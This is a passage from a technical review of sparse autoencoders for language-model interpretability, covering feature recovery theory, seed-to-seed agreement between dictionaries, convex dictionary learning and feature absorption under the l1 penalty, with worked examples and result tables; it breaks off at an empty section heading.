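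Their other result concerns the best solutions to the simplified loss, which is zero whenever the SAE reconstructs each feature direction on its own. With spare latents, many dictionaries achieve this. For a ReLU SAE, one can easily be built from any d perpendicular directions by giving each direction and its opposite a latent. One latent in each pair fires and supplies the part of the activation along that direction, so together the 2d latents reconstruct every activation perfectly. For GPT-2 small, 1,536 latents are enough, and their directions can be unrelated to the network. Only pressure towards sparse codes can exclude such solutions, and the simplified loss has no sparsity penalty.

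The simplified loss is also accurate only under extreme sparsity. With n features, each absent with probability S, it differs from the true loss by at most

n²C(1 − S)²

where C is the largest squared error on any input. If the average input contains one feature, this equals C, which is uninformative because the loss itself can't exceed C. The theory therefore needs inputs that mostly contain no feature at all. In the synthetic benchmark that Tang and colleagues built to test it, each of 1,000 features is present in 1% of inputs. The average input contains ten, and only about one in 2,300 contains exactly one.

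Some SAEs do much better on that benchmark than the theory might suggest. The features have 768 dimensions, the SAEs have 16,000 latents, and a feature counts as recovered if some latent's encoder direction has a cosine above 0.95 with it. The TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs recovered about 84% or 85% of the features, while the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs recovered none. The average best cosine for ReLU was 0.205, compared with about 0.15 for random directions.

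Tang and colleagues propose a remedy called feature anchoring, which adds a penalty that pulls some latents towards directions already known to be features. Recovery of the other features rose by three to five percentage points for the three TopK-type designs. They also tested image embeddings from the vision model CLIP, using the average embedding of each image class as a stand-in for a true feature. There, recovery rose from 0% to about 24%. Class averages probably share a large component, so a latent pulled towards one would also move closer to the others, which may account for part of the gain.

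### Right directions, wrong codes

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, find that even perfectly trained SAEs generally fail to recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse. The model they study again has no offsets or l1 penalty, and its decoder is the transpose of its encoder.

In Cui and colleagues' main theorem, the true dictionary W is an optimal solution if the features' directions form certain regular shapes, such as opposite pairs or triangles. But the code for true feature values z is then ReLU(WᵀWz), which usually differs from z. For example, with three directions at 120 degrees and true values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. The paper calls the reduced values feature shrinking and the zeros feature vanishing. The shrinking comes from overlap between the features, so it occurs even without an l1 penalty.

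Some of this loss is unavoidable. Three directions at 120 degrees add up to zero, so the values 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation as 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. No method can tell from the activation alone which set produced it, and l1 minimisation would return the sparser one. The SAE's codes of 0.3, 0 and 0 are worse because they don't reproduce the activation. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* makes the general point that a correct dictionary does not guarantee correct codes, even with perfect reconstruction.

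The theorem makes wide ReLU SAEs look better than they are. Four latents along two perpendicular directions and their opposites can reconstruct every point in the plane exactly, while the three true directions leave an error when two features occur together. So with four latents instead of three, the true dictionary is no longer optimal, and the SAE can get the directions wrong as well as the codes.

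When features are so rare that practically every input contains at most one, the true dictionary is optimal and the codes are correct. Cui and colleagues also prove that this solution is unique if the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features. Both results assume that no two feature directions form an acute angle. At most 2d directions in d dimensions can satisfy this, which allows 1,536 features in GPT-2 small. Their synthetic test violates this assumption, with 200 features in 20 dimensions, where the limit is 40. It still shows the predicted trend, with each latent responding to fewer features as the features become rarer.

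Their remedy starts from the gap between the reconstruction error and the error that matters for interpretation. If r is the difference between the true code and the SAE's code, the first is ‖Wr‖² and the second is ‖r‖². Mistakes in the code that cancel in the reconstruction do not increase ‖Wr‖². A reweighted SAE multiplies the reconstruction error in each coordinate by a weight, which is smaller for coordinates that mix many features. The true amount of mixing is unknown, so they estimate it, for example from the variance.

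In an experiment on Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs were trained for all twelve layers, and a language model described each latent and predicted when it fires. The predictions were between 72% and 80% accurate for ordinary SAEs. Reweighting at the stronger of two settings raised accuracy at every layer, by 3.8 percentage points on average. More accurate predictions are evidence of more readable latents, but nobody knows Pythia's true features, so the experiment can't show that the reweighted SAEs recover more of them.

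### SAEs trained from different seeds

Without known features, researchers can still check whether two SAEs agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and varied only the random seed for the initial weights. Since latents have no natural order, they paired each latent in one SAE with one in the other to make the average cosine as high as possible, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to 46 degrees.

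Two SAEs with 32,768 latents for a feedforward layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents. Two with 131,072 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Wider SAEs and larger values of k reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. On GPT-2, ReLU and gated SAEs with an l1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs did.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reply that suitable training gives consistent dictionaries. They pair the latents in a similar way but report the average cosine between paired decoder directions, ignoring sign. This average reached about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. The next table lists these results alongside those of a larger experiment in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, for which Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2.

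| Source | Model and site | Latents | Measure of agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, feedforward layer | 32,768 | Share of latents with a close match in both encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, feedforward layer | 131,072 | Same | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | Average chance that a close decoder match appears in another run | about 75% |
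| Song, Muhamed and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream | 16,384 | Average cosine of paired decoder directions | about 0.80 |

The 0.80 and 42% figures are less contradictory than they look. An average cosine of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of latents match, and Song, Muhamed and colleagues used half as many latents and studied a different part of the model. For each type of SAE, they also chose the settings that gave the highest agreement. That choice is reasonable for showing what training can achieve, but it makes their result weaker evidence about SAEs tuned for other purposes.

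They disagree with Paulo and Belrose about architecture. They found that TopK and BatchTopK were the most consistent and that ordinary l1 SAEs did worse, partly because many of the l1 latents rarely fired. The other evidence mostly favours l1. Delisle and Tan found that adding an l1 penalty to TopK made the most important latents far more reproducible. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs for Gemma-2-2B trained on 50 million tokens with versions trained on 500 million. By Paulo and Belrose's criterion, 47% of latents matched between the two versions for ReLU with an l1 penalty, and 29% for BatchTopK. The two designs also differed in how many latents fired, so this comparison doesn't settle the matter.

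Song, Muhamed and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect consistency, based on an existing uniqueness theorem with the same kC² count as Hillar and Sommer's. They argue that a TopK SAE meets the theorem's conditions if it reconstructs the data perfectly and its encoder returns the code z whenever the input is Wz. But a one-layer encoder can't do this for every k-sparse code if k is at least 2 and there are more latents than dimensions, by essentially the same rank argument that O'Neill and colleagues use. The dictionary may still satisfy the theorem's requirement, but the training objective doesn't ensure it.

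The synthetic experiment is more persuasive. With 16 features in 8 dimensions, 3 of them active at a time, the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions was 0.97 for TopK and 0.63 for the standard SAE. The experiment used 50,000 random codes, whereas the theorem requires 940,800 specific ones.

### What disagreement between runs shows

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to non-convexity, which gives the loss many local optima. This explanation also requires different dictionaries with similar losses, because solutions that differ only in the order of their latents contain the same features. There seem to be many such dictionaries. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, a BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the version trained on 500 million, but only 2.2% of its latents matched that version's.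 Unfinished training probably contributes too, since overlap grows with training time.

If two SAEs contain different latents, at least one of them is not a complete list of the network's features, but every latent in both could still be genuine. Song, Muhamed and colleagues show something close to this on synthetic data with 80 true features and 160 latents. The learned dictionaries matched the true features with an average cosine similarity of 0.95 but matched each other with only 0.77, because different runs used their spare latents differently. With 80 latents for 800 features, the figures were 0.75 and 0.60.

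Paulo and Belrose's data are evidence against the simplest version of the idea that each SAE draws a random sample from a larger stock of equally good features. If every latent had the same 42% chance of appearing in another run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight other SAEs they trained, but about 35% were. Gerasimov and colleagues found more directly that latents differ in how often they reappear: many reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few were in between.

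The unstable latents may be different ways of dividing up the same space. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions in one SAE, and the classifier worked almost as well on another SAE. They conclude that the unstable directions span a reproducible subspace for which each run picks different axes. But the subspace's effective dimension is roughly 60% that of the full space, so even two unrelated subspaces of that size would overlap a good deal, which makes the classifier result better evidence than the overlap.

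Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the latents are right, either, because two SAEs can agree when they share a bias or a starting point. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind interpretability team that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, which may explain why another group could match its latents across layers. The comparison of data budgets may have a similar problem. In two of its three example pairs, the matched latents have the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different weights.

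A latent that appears in only one run can still have a good label. One of Paulo and Belrose's latents fires on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1, even though the latent matched to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. Shared latents had better descriptions on average, but many unshared ones were easy to describe. Seed dependence is a bigger problem for the claim that a latent is one of the variables the network uses, because a researcher who used another seed might never have proposed that variable.

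Gerasimov and colleagues tested causal importance separately by removing groups of latents and measuring how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token. Because unstable latents fire less often, they removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but removing the unstable ones still hurt predictions much less. Most of what the SAE contributes to the model's predictions therefore comes from latents that reappear across seeds. This result is an average over ordinary text, so an unstable latent could still matter in the few contexts where it fires.

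## The convex form of dictionary learning and its solution

Dictionary learning becomes convex when there is no limit on the number of atoms. Bach, Mairal and Ponce (2008), in *Convex Sparse Matrix Factorizations*, worked out this version of the problem, and the representer theorem applies to it even though the dictionary is learned. They also found that the solution under the l1 penalty is a copy of the training data.

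### Why the limit on atoms matters

In the earlier example with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), averaging two optimal solutions gave a bad one, because averaging the dictionaries entry by entry produced two diagonal atoms. Instead, we can put the two dictionaries side by side and halve all the codes. The result has four atoms instead of two, reconstructs both activations exactly, and has the same l1 norm as the originals. We can always combine solutions this way if the number of atoms is unlimited, but not if it is limited to two.

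To use this, let X̂ be a matrix of reconstructed activations with one column for each input. Let Ω(X̂) be the smallest total l1 norm of any codes that produce X̂ from unit-length atoms, however many atoms that takes. Putting dictionaries side by side shows that the average of two matrices never costs more than the average of their costs, so Ω is convex. Bach and colleagues prove that it is a norm. Training then means choosing X̂ to minimise

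‖X − X̂‖² + λΩ(X̂)

where X holds the true activations and the first term adds up the squared errors. The product of two unknowns has disappeared, because the reconstruction itself is now the unknown. Yu, Zhang and Schuurmans (2014), in *Generalized Conditional Gradient for Sparse Estimation*, derive the same form by this change of variables and note that the problem is still non-convex in the two separate factors.

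The error now depends on the unknown through a fixed linear map, so the general extreme-point theorem applies. The building blocks are single atoms, each multiplied by its list of coefficients over all inputs. With N activations of d entries each, there are dN measurements, so some solution uses at most dN blocks. Bach and colleagues conjectured in 2008 that the number of atoms needed could be unbounded for some penalties of this type, but Bach (2013), in *Convex relaxations of structured matrix factorizations*, used Carathéodory's theorem to show that dN atoms are always enough.

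### The optimal dictionary copies the data

For the l1 penalty, Ω has a simple formula. Suppose a reconstructed activation x̂ is a sum z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … of unit-length atoms. Each term is a step of length |zⱼ|, and the steps together lead from the origin to x̂. The straight line is the shortest route, so

‖x̂‖ ≤ |z₁| + |z₂| + …

A single atom in the direction of x̂ gives equality. If the number of atoms is unlimited, every activation can have its own such atom, so Ω(X̂) is the sum of the lengths of the reconstructed activations. Bach and colleagues get the same result by duality. They store each data point as a row, so their Ω is the sum of the row lengths.

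The problem now splits into a separate problem for each activation. The solution shortens each activation by λ/2, or sets it to zero if its length is less than λ/2. This is the shrinkage that the l1 penalty causes in single latents, applied to whole vectors. The dictionary consists of the directions of the activations.

The following table works this out for three activations without an offset, when the reconstruction has to be exact.

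| Activation | Code with atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) | l1 norm | Code with atoms (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) | l1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (3, 4) | 7 | (5, 0) | 5 |
| (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 2 | (0, 2) | 2 |
| (6, 8) | (6, 8) | 14 | (10, 0) | 10 |
| Total | | 23 | | 17 |

The lengths of the activations are 5, 2 and 10, which sum to 17, so no dictionary of any size can go below 17. Two atoms are enough for three activations because (3, 4) and (6, 8) lie on the same ray from the origin.

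Suppose the network built these activations from two features that lie along the axes. The true dictionary has a penalty of 23, which is higher than the penalty for a dictionary that contains a mixture of the two features. This happens whenever an activation contains two features in different directions, because one atom along their sum has a lower penalty than two separate atoms. For two perpendicular features of strength 1, the penalty is 2 with separate atoms and 1.41 with a single atom. In this setting, the first two premises of the argument hold and the third fails, unless every activation contains only one feature.

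The solution would also score very well on the usual measures. Its L0 is at most 1, and it is reproducible. The inequality above is strict unless all the active atoms point the same way, so every optimal dictionary must contain the direction of every activation longer than λ/2. Two wide enough dictionaries trained to the optimum on the same data would therefore have the same live atoms, apart from duplicates, even though neither would separate any activation into parts.

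This is because each extreme point of Ω's unit ball is a matrix with a single nonzero column, of length one, which pairs one input with one direction. A block that uses the same atom for two inputs is not extreme, because it is a weighted average of two extreme points. The solution needs at most N pairs, but the representer theorem allows up to dN, or an average of d active latents per input, which is the same bound as for a frozen dictionary.

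Kernel methods and dictionary learning both build their solution from the training data. A kernel method adds up kernel evaluations centred on the training points to form one function. A peak centred on one measurement also changes the prediction at neighbouring points, so the l1 penalty can often remove a peak when the others can fit its measurement. In dictionary learning, every input has its own code, and the penalty is the same for reusing an atom as for using a new one, so there is no benefit to sharing atoms between rays. The methods also have different purposes. Nobody interprets the centre of a kernel evaluation as a concept, because it is just a place where someone made a measurement, and the atoms of an SAE have the same status in the wide-dictionary limit.

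### Completely positive matrices

Dorrell reaches the same limit by a different route, with the non-negative codes and the offset b that SAEs use. The first step uses the freedom to rescale a latent without changing the reconstruction. Let zⱼ be the list of latent j's activations over all N inputs. We can drop the rule that atoms have length one and charge each latent

(λ/2)(‖wⱼ‖² + ‖zⱼ‖₁²)

where ‖zⱼ‖₁ is the sum of the latent's activations. At the cheapest scaling the two terms are equal and add up to λ‖wⱼ‖‖zⱼ‖₁, the original penalty for an atom of length one.

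The second step removes the dictionary. For given codes, finding the best W is now an ordinary least-squares problem with a squared penalty, and it has an explicit solution. Substituting it leaves an expression that depends on the codes only through Q = ZᵀZ, the N × N matrix of inner products between the codes of different inputs. Without the offset, and up to a constant factor, the expression is

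Tr[(Q + (λ/2)I)⁻¹XᵀX] + (the sum of all entries of Q)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries. Both terms are convex in Q. The second is the l1 penalty in a new form. In the example with three activations, the balanced scaling of the two-atom solution gives a Q whose entries add up to 17.

Q must equal ZᵀZ for some Z without negative entries, which makes it a completely positive matrix. Completely positive matrices form a convex set, because adding two of them corresponds to stacking the two sets of codes, just as with the dictionaries placed side by side. The only non-convex restriction comes from the width of the SAE, since Z has one row per latent. For any completely positive N × N matrix, Z needs at most N(N + 1)/2 rows, which is also the number of independent entries in a symmetric N × N matrix. An SAE with that many latents therefore faces no restriction, and the problem is convex. Bach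 had found the same count for a related factorisation, also using Carathéodory's theorem, and had pointed out the connection to completely positive matrices.

This version is convex but still hard to solve, because deciding whether a given matrix is completely positive is NP-hard. Dorrell describes the reformulation as more useful for theory than for practice.

### Rays from the offset

The solution to Dorrell's version again has at most one distinct atom direction active for each input. The rays now start at b instead of the origin, and all the activations on one ray can share an atom. Activations within λ/2 of b get a code of zero. (Dorrell writes the penalty constant as 2λ, so the same distance appears there as λ.)

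When the penalty is small, the best offset is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations. For the three activations in the table, this is the activation (3, 4). The other two are 3.61 and 5 away from it, so the total l1 norm falls from 17 to 8.61. There are still two atoms, but they are now (−0.83, −0.55) and (0.6, 0.8). One of the two directions changed because the offset moved, although the data are the same.

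Dorrell tested this on points arranged in a two-dimensional cross. Only four of the dictionary's 30 latents became active, one for each arm. This also settles whether wider SAEs keep dividing their latents into narrower ones. Dorrell writes in the conference abstract that the splitting can stop, and in the full paper that it continues indefinitely. The two statements are compatible, since splitting can continue until every ray has an atom. If every activation lies on its own ray, this takes one atom for each activation outside the zero-code region.

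### A test for another latent

We can check whether a dictionary is wide enough by asking whether one more latent would reduce the loss. Suppose a new latent with direction w fires with a small strength ε on one input, and r is the residual for that input. The error falls by about 2ε⟨w, r⟩ and the penalty rises by λε. The best direction is along r, so the new latent helps exactly when ‖r‖ is greater than λ/2. Letting it fire on several inputs doesn't change the condition. Dorrell's test therefore requires every residual to have length at most λ/2. A locally optimal solution that passes is globally optimal, even compared with solutions that use wider dictionaries.

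In the example with atoms along the axes and λ = 1, the best code for (3, 4) is (2.5, 3.5). The residual is (0.5, 0.5), with length 0.71, so the test fails. With an atom along (3, 4), the residual has length 0.5 and the test succeeds.

An optimal code can pass the test only if all latents active on the input point in the same direction. Every active latent must have an inner product of exactly λ/2 with the residual. If the residual's length is at most λ/2, the only unit vector that can have this inner product is the one pointing along the residual.

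Dorrell's measurements on Bloom's SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small show how far a real SAE is from this point. A normalisation in the training loss makes λ/2 vary with the activation, and its median is 2.32. The inner product between active latents and residuals has a median of 2.38, so the active latents come close to the condition for an optimal code. But the SAE leaves 14% of the variance unexplained, so a typical residual is about twelve times the test's maximum length. More latents would lower the loss, but that isn't a reason to add them, because an SAE that passed the test would only have memorised its training data.

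### Local minima in very wide dictionaries

Dorrell writes that convexity makes every local minimum global once the dictionary has N(N + 1)/2 atoms. Bach and colleagues had warned that training W and Z directly may leave several local minima even when the dictionary is very wide. The two claims concern different variables, since the problem is convex in Q or in X̂, but a training algorithm changes the atoms and codes. A small change in X̂ may require a large change in the atoms and codes.

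Suppose an SAE is trained on one activation, (1, 0), with λ = 0.5, and its thousand latents all point along (0, 1) and are off. The loss is 1, although a single latent along (1, 0) would reduce it to 0.44. Turning the latents slightly while they are off doesn't change the loss, and switching one on after a slight turn adds more to the penalty than it removes from the error. This is a local minimum, and adding more latents that point along (0, 1) doesn't remove it.

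There is still a way out that never raises the loss. One latent can turn to (1, 0) while it is off, which leaves the loss unchanged, and then switch on. Haeffele and Vidal (2017) prove in *Structured Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* that when there are more than dN atoms, every starting point has a path to a global minimum along which the loss never rises.

This follows from the argument that proves the representer theorem by removing surplus atoms from an l1 solution. Each latent contributes a matrix with dN entries to the reconstruction, so with more than dN latents, the same argument can set one latent's contribution to zero. That latent can then take any direction, and if the loss is not yet at its minimum, some direction lowers it. Haeffele and Vidal also prove that a local minimum is global if it contains a latent whose atom and code are both zero. That result doesn't apply to the idle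 latents in the example, because their atoms still have length one.

Their theorems cover the l1 penalty on the codes if the codes are free variables, not the output of an encoder. They call this case "relatively uninteresting" because one optimal solution uses the data as the dictionary and the identity matrix as the codes.

They also caution that gradient descent will not necessarily find a path that never goes uphill. In the example with a thousand latents, gradient descent stays at its starting point. Other starting points cause no trouble. With the three activations from the table and atoms along the axes, turning the atom (1, 0) towards (3, 4) steadily reduces the l1 penalty of an exact fit, from 23 to 19.2 after 30 degrees and to 17 at the end. So Bach and colleagues' warning still holds for gradient training, but Haeffele and Vidal add that no barrier surrounds the bad solutions once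 the dictionary is wide enough.

### The width this would take

The next table compares these thresholds with two real cases. The first is Bloom's SAE with the 65,024 tokens on which Dorrell tested it, far fewer than training an SAE requires. The second is the widest SAE that Bricken and colleagues trained, with about 8 billion activations.

| | GPT-2 small, 65,024 test tokens | Bricken and colleagues, 8 billion activations |
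|---|---|---|
| Entries per activation (d) | 768 | 512 |
| Latents in the SAE | 24,576 | 131,072 |
| One atom per activation (N) | 65,024 | 8 billion |
| Haeffele and Vidal's threshold (more than dN) | 50 million | 4 trillion |
| Dorrell's threshold, N(N + 1)/2 | 2.1 billion | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ |

The thresholds differ because N atoms are enough to represent the best solution, while Dorrell's much larger number ensures that the dictionary can produce every possible Q, including suboptimal ones.

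No real SAE comes near even the smallest of these numbers. In the second case there are about 61,000 activations for each latent. An SAE with a million latents, the largest size in Gemma Scope 2, could copy its training data only if it trained on about a million activations, or if many of its activations shared rays or lay close to the offset. Language model activations probably rarely share a ray exactly, because each one depends on all the preceding text.

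The one-layer encoder is less of an obstacle than the width. If all the activations have the same length, they lie on a sphere, and a flat boundary can separate any one of them from the rest, so a ReLU latent can fire on that activation alone. Dorrell also notes that the convex form in terms of Q still holds when a ReLU encoder must produce the codes.

Real SAEs therefore avoid copying their data mainly because their width is limited. With 61,000 activations per latent, each latent has to be used for many inputs, so it can represent something they have in common. But limiting the width also makes the problem non-convex. The theorem does not establish which shared directions a narrow SAE will learn, or whether they are the network's own.

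### Making shared atoms cheaper

Bach and colleagues knew that a copy of the data was not a useful dictionary and looked for a convex penalty that avoids this solution. Penalizing each atom by the l2 norm of its activations over all inputs lowers the penalty for sharing atoms between inputs. One atom that fires with strength 1 on a hundred inputs then adds 10 to the penalty, while a hundred separate atoms, each active on one input, add 100. With this penalty alone, Ω is the nuclear norm, and the solution is the singular value decomposition with its smaller components removed or reduced. This solution needs at most d atoms, but almost every atom is active on almost every input.

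Their remedy mixes the two norms. The squared cost of a latent is

(1 − ν)‖zⱼ‖₁² + ν‖zⱼ‖₂²

where ν between 0 and 1 sets the balance between sparse codes and a small dictionary. They prove that other ways of combining the two norms lead to the same solutions for a suitable ν and λ. Unlike the pure cases, though, the mixed penalty has no known formula, and they had no efficient algorithm to compute it. They replaced it with a lower bound that is convex and computable. An optional rounding step then starts from that solution and gradually restores the original penalty.

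They compared this method with ordinary non-convex dictionary learning on synthetic data. Each input was a random combination of a few atoms plus noise, and the task was to recover the noise-free data. They used the true answer to choose the best settings for every method. The table lists some of the results for 200 inputs as the change in squared error compared with a plain singular value decomposition, so negative numbers are improvements.

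| Dimensions | True atoms | Active per input | Non-convex | Convex with rounding | Convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 2 | −45.5% | −16.4% | −7.0% |
| 20 | 20 | 2 | −40.9% | −18.9% | −14.8% |
| 10 | 40 | 2 | −7.6% | −10.1% | −9.9% |
| 20 | 40 | 4 | −1.7% | −6.3% | −5.3% |
| 20 | 40 | 8 | +9.4% | −1.0% | −0.4% |

When the codes were very sparse and the dictionary was small, the non-convex method performed much better, despite its local minima. The convex method did better with large dictionaries or less sparse codes, though in those cases it only slightly outperformed the singular value decomposition. Some of the convex method's weakness may come from the lower bound rather than from the convex problem itself.

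It's hard to say which row resembles an SAE, because SAEs have very sparse codes, which favoured the non-convex method, but also many more atoms than dimensions, which favoured the convex one. Bloom's SAEs have 32 atoms per dimension, while the experiment tested no more than four. The experiment also measured only the error. Bach and colleagues chose not to compare the learned atoms with the true ones because of unsolved problems with identifiability, so their results don't directly show whether either method finds the right features.

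Richard, Obozinski and Vert (2014), in *Tight convex relaxations for sparse matrix factorization*, read the 2008 results as evidence that such convex versions are too coarse to succeed. They propose a tighter penalty whose building blocks have a fixed number of nonzero entries. In SAE terms, one version lets each block pair an atom with at most q inputs. Setting q = 1 again gives the copy of the data, and q = N gives the nuclear norm. Intermediate values encourage inputs to share atoms up to that limit. They prove that, in several estimation tasks, their penalty needs less data than the l1 norm, the nuclear norm or any mixture of the two. These problems are convex but NP-hard, so in practice they also rely on heuristics.

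### Infinitely wide two-layer networks

Removing the limit on width has a more useful result for ordinary two-layer networks that learn a single function. Such a network computes

f(x) = c₁ReLU(⟨v₁, x⟩) + c₂ReLU(⟨v₂, x⟩) + …

where each vⱼ holds the incoming weights of one neuron. Like an SAE, it has to learn both its building blocks and their coefficients. Del Grande, Brune and Carioni (2026), in *A Dual Certificate Approach to Sparsity in Infinite-Width Shallow Neural Networks*, study the version with infinitely many neurons. Every possible unit vector v is then available from the start, and training only has to decide how much weight to put on each. The problem is convex in those weights.

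With a penalty on the total absolute weight, the representer theorem guarantees a solution with at most n neurons for n data points. Del Grande and colleagues prove that, for ReLU, every solution has finitely many neurons. The proof uses the same kind of scores as the duality proof of the l1 theorem, so only neurons with the extreme scores of +1 or −1 can be active. For ReLU, the score is a piecewise linear function of v, whose pieces depend on which data points activate the neuron. Within each piece, at most one unit vector can reach an extreme score. Since there are finitely many pieces, the number of neurons is bounded, although the bound can be larger than n. The solution may still not be unique, and Del Grande and colleagues give separate conditions under which it is.

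Each neuron in these networks has one output coefficient that applies to all inputs, so the networks don't simply copy their data. This makes them closer to the kernel method than to dictionary learning, where every input has its own code.

An SAE is also a two-layer ReLU network, but its penalty differs from the one Del Grande and colleagues use. Theirs counts a neuron's weight once, however many inputs activate it, while an SAE's l1 penalty adds a term every time a latent fires. Their theorem therefore doesn't establish how many latents an l1 SAE needs or what those latents represent.

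## Which features the l1 penalty prefers

An SAE of ordinary width has to use each latent for many inputs. When one feature occurs only together with another, the shared directions with the lowest l1 penalty aren't the network's own features, so Premise 3 doesn't hold in general.

### Absorption

Suppose a network represents "dog" and "labrador" by perpendicular directions of length one. Every labrador is a dog, so text about a labrador produces the activation (1, 1), while text about any other dog produces (1, 0). An SAE with two latents can reconstruct both exactly in two ways:

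| Dictionary | Atom 1 | Atom 2 | l1 norm, other dog | l1 norm, labrador | Active latents, labrador |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True features | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Merged | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |

The merged dictionary has a lower l1 penalty. Its l1 norms equal the lengths of the two activations, which is the minimum for a dictionary of any width. The first latent's atom still points exactly along "dog", but the latent now fires for every dog except labradors. Both dictionaries satisfy the representer theorem's bound of two active latents.

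Better training would not help either. If we mix an amount δ of "dog" into the second atom and rescale it to length one, the l1 norm for a labrador is

√(1 + δ²) + 1 − δ

which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ goes from 0 to 1. The true dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum. A one-layer encoder can follow the whole path, because the first latent only has to subtract δ times the "labrador" part of the input.

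Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* and produced it in a small l1 SAE with four latents. When four perpendicular features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. They then let the second feature occur only when the first did, without changing how often the second occurred. The first latent stopped firing whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent's atom became the sum of the two features' directions. The other two latents were still correct.

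They looked for absorption in language models using spelling, where the right answer is known. They asked Gemma-2-2B for the first letter of many words and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples, to read each letter from the model's activations. For each letter, they then picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. No SAE did as well as the probes. The latents of very sparse SAEs tended to miss words that start with their letter, while those of less sparse SAEs tended to fire on words that don't.

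One latent in layer 3 looks like a good detector of words that start with S, but it doesn't fire on "short". Instead, a latent for the word "short" fires. Its atom has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Setting this latent to zero had a far larger effect on the model's spelling of "short" than removing any other latent. The effect nearly vanished when the experimenters removed the part of its atom along the probe's direction before repeating the test. So the model uses the "starts with S" direction for this word, but the SAE includes that direction in the latent for "short".

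Chanin and colleagues detect such cases automatically. They count a word if the probe recognises its first letter, all the main latents for that letter are off, and one other latent has by far the largest causal effect and is slightly aligned with the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of these words divided by the number the probe classifies correctly. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and the rate rose with both width and sparsity. The rate is probably an underestimate, because it excludes cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent fires weakly. But spelling may be an unusually bad case. Every word has a fixed first letter, so any latent for a single word can absorb that letter's feature.

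### A condition on pairs of latents

Hierarchies are one case of a more general rule. Dorrell derives a condition that the latents of an optimal l1 dictionary must meet. For two latents i and j that are both off on at least one input, it says

1 − cos θ ≤ (largest zⱼ on any input where zᵢ = 0) / (average zⱼ over all inputs)

where θ is the angle between their atoms.

We can derive this inequality by making a small change to the code. Wherever latent j fires, we lower latent i by ε times zⱼ, and we add ε times atom i to atom j so that the reconstruction stays the same. The penalty on latent i falls by ε times the average of zⱼ. The change also lengthens atom j by ε cos θ, and rescaling it to length one adds ε cos θ times the average of zⱼ to the penalty. Overall, the penalty falls by ε(1 − cos θ) times the average of zⱼ.

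The change fails on inputs where j fires and i is off, because zᵢ would become negative. To prevent this, we must raise latent i on every input by ε times the largest zⱼ among those inputs and correct the offset b. The pair is stable against this change if raising latent i increases the l1 penalty by at least as much as the change reduces it, which is the condition the inequality expresses.

Features that occur independently easily satisfy the condition. If the "labrador" latent fires with strength 1 on 1% of inputs, its average is 0.01, so with perpendicular atoms it only has to reach 0.01 on a single input where "dog" is off. But if labradors never occur without dogs, the right-hand side is zero, and the pair satisfies the condition only if both atoms point in the same direction. Absorption removes the violation by turning "dog" into "dog, but not labrador", so that each latent fires without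 the other.

Dorrell tested the condition on Bloom's SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using text from the same source as the training data. Among about 3,700 latents that fired on more than 0.5% of tokens, none of the 14 million ordered pairs violated it. Including rarer latents raised the number of pairs to 77 million, and again none violated it. A version of the test for larger groups of latents also found no violations, though that search was not exhaustive.

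This result is weaker than the number of pairs suggests, since a single token on which j fires without i can be enough for a pair to pass. It also doesn't show that the latents are the network's features, because the merged dictionary for dogs passes and the true one fails. The test is more useful for detecting when an SAE no longer suits its data. Violations appeared when Dorrell applied the same SAE to the activations of other layers:

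| Layer | Variance left unexplained | Pairs that violate the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77% | 146 |
| 6 | 47% | 22 |
| 7 | 30% | 0 |
| 8 (trained here) | 14% | 0 |
| 9 | 25% | 0 |
| 10 | 138% | 3 |

They also appeared in French and German text and in computer code. In English text, one latent responds to foreign phrases such as "Le Monde Diplomatique". In French text, it fires so often that a latent for words like "as" never fires without it. Another latent responds to islands and beaches in web text, but in Python code it fires inside nested indentation. A label that is accurate on the training data can therefore be wrong on other data.

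### Splitting and composition

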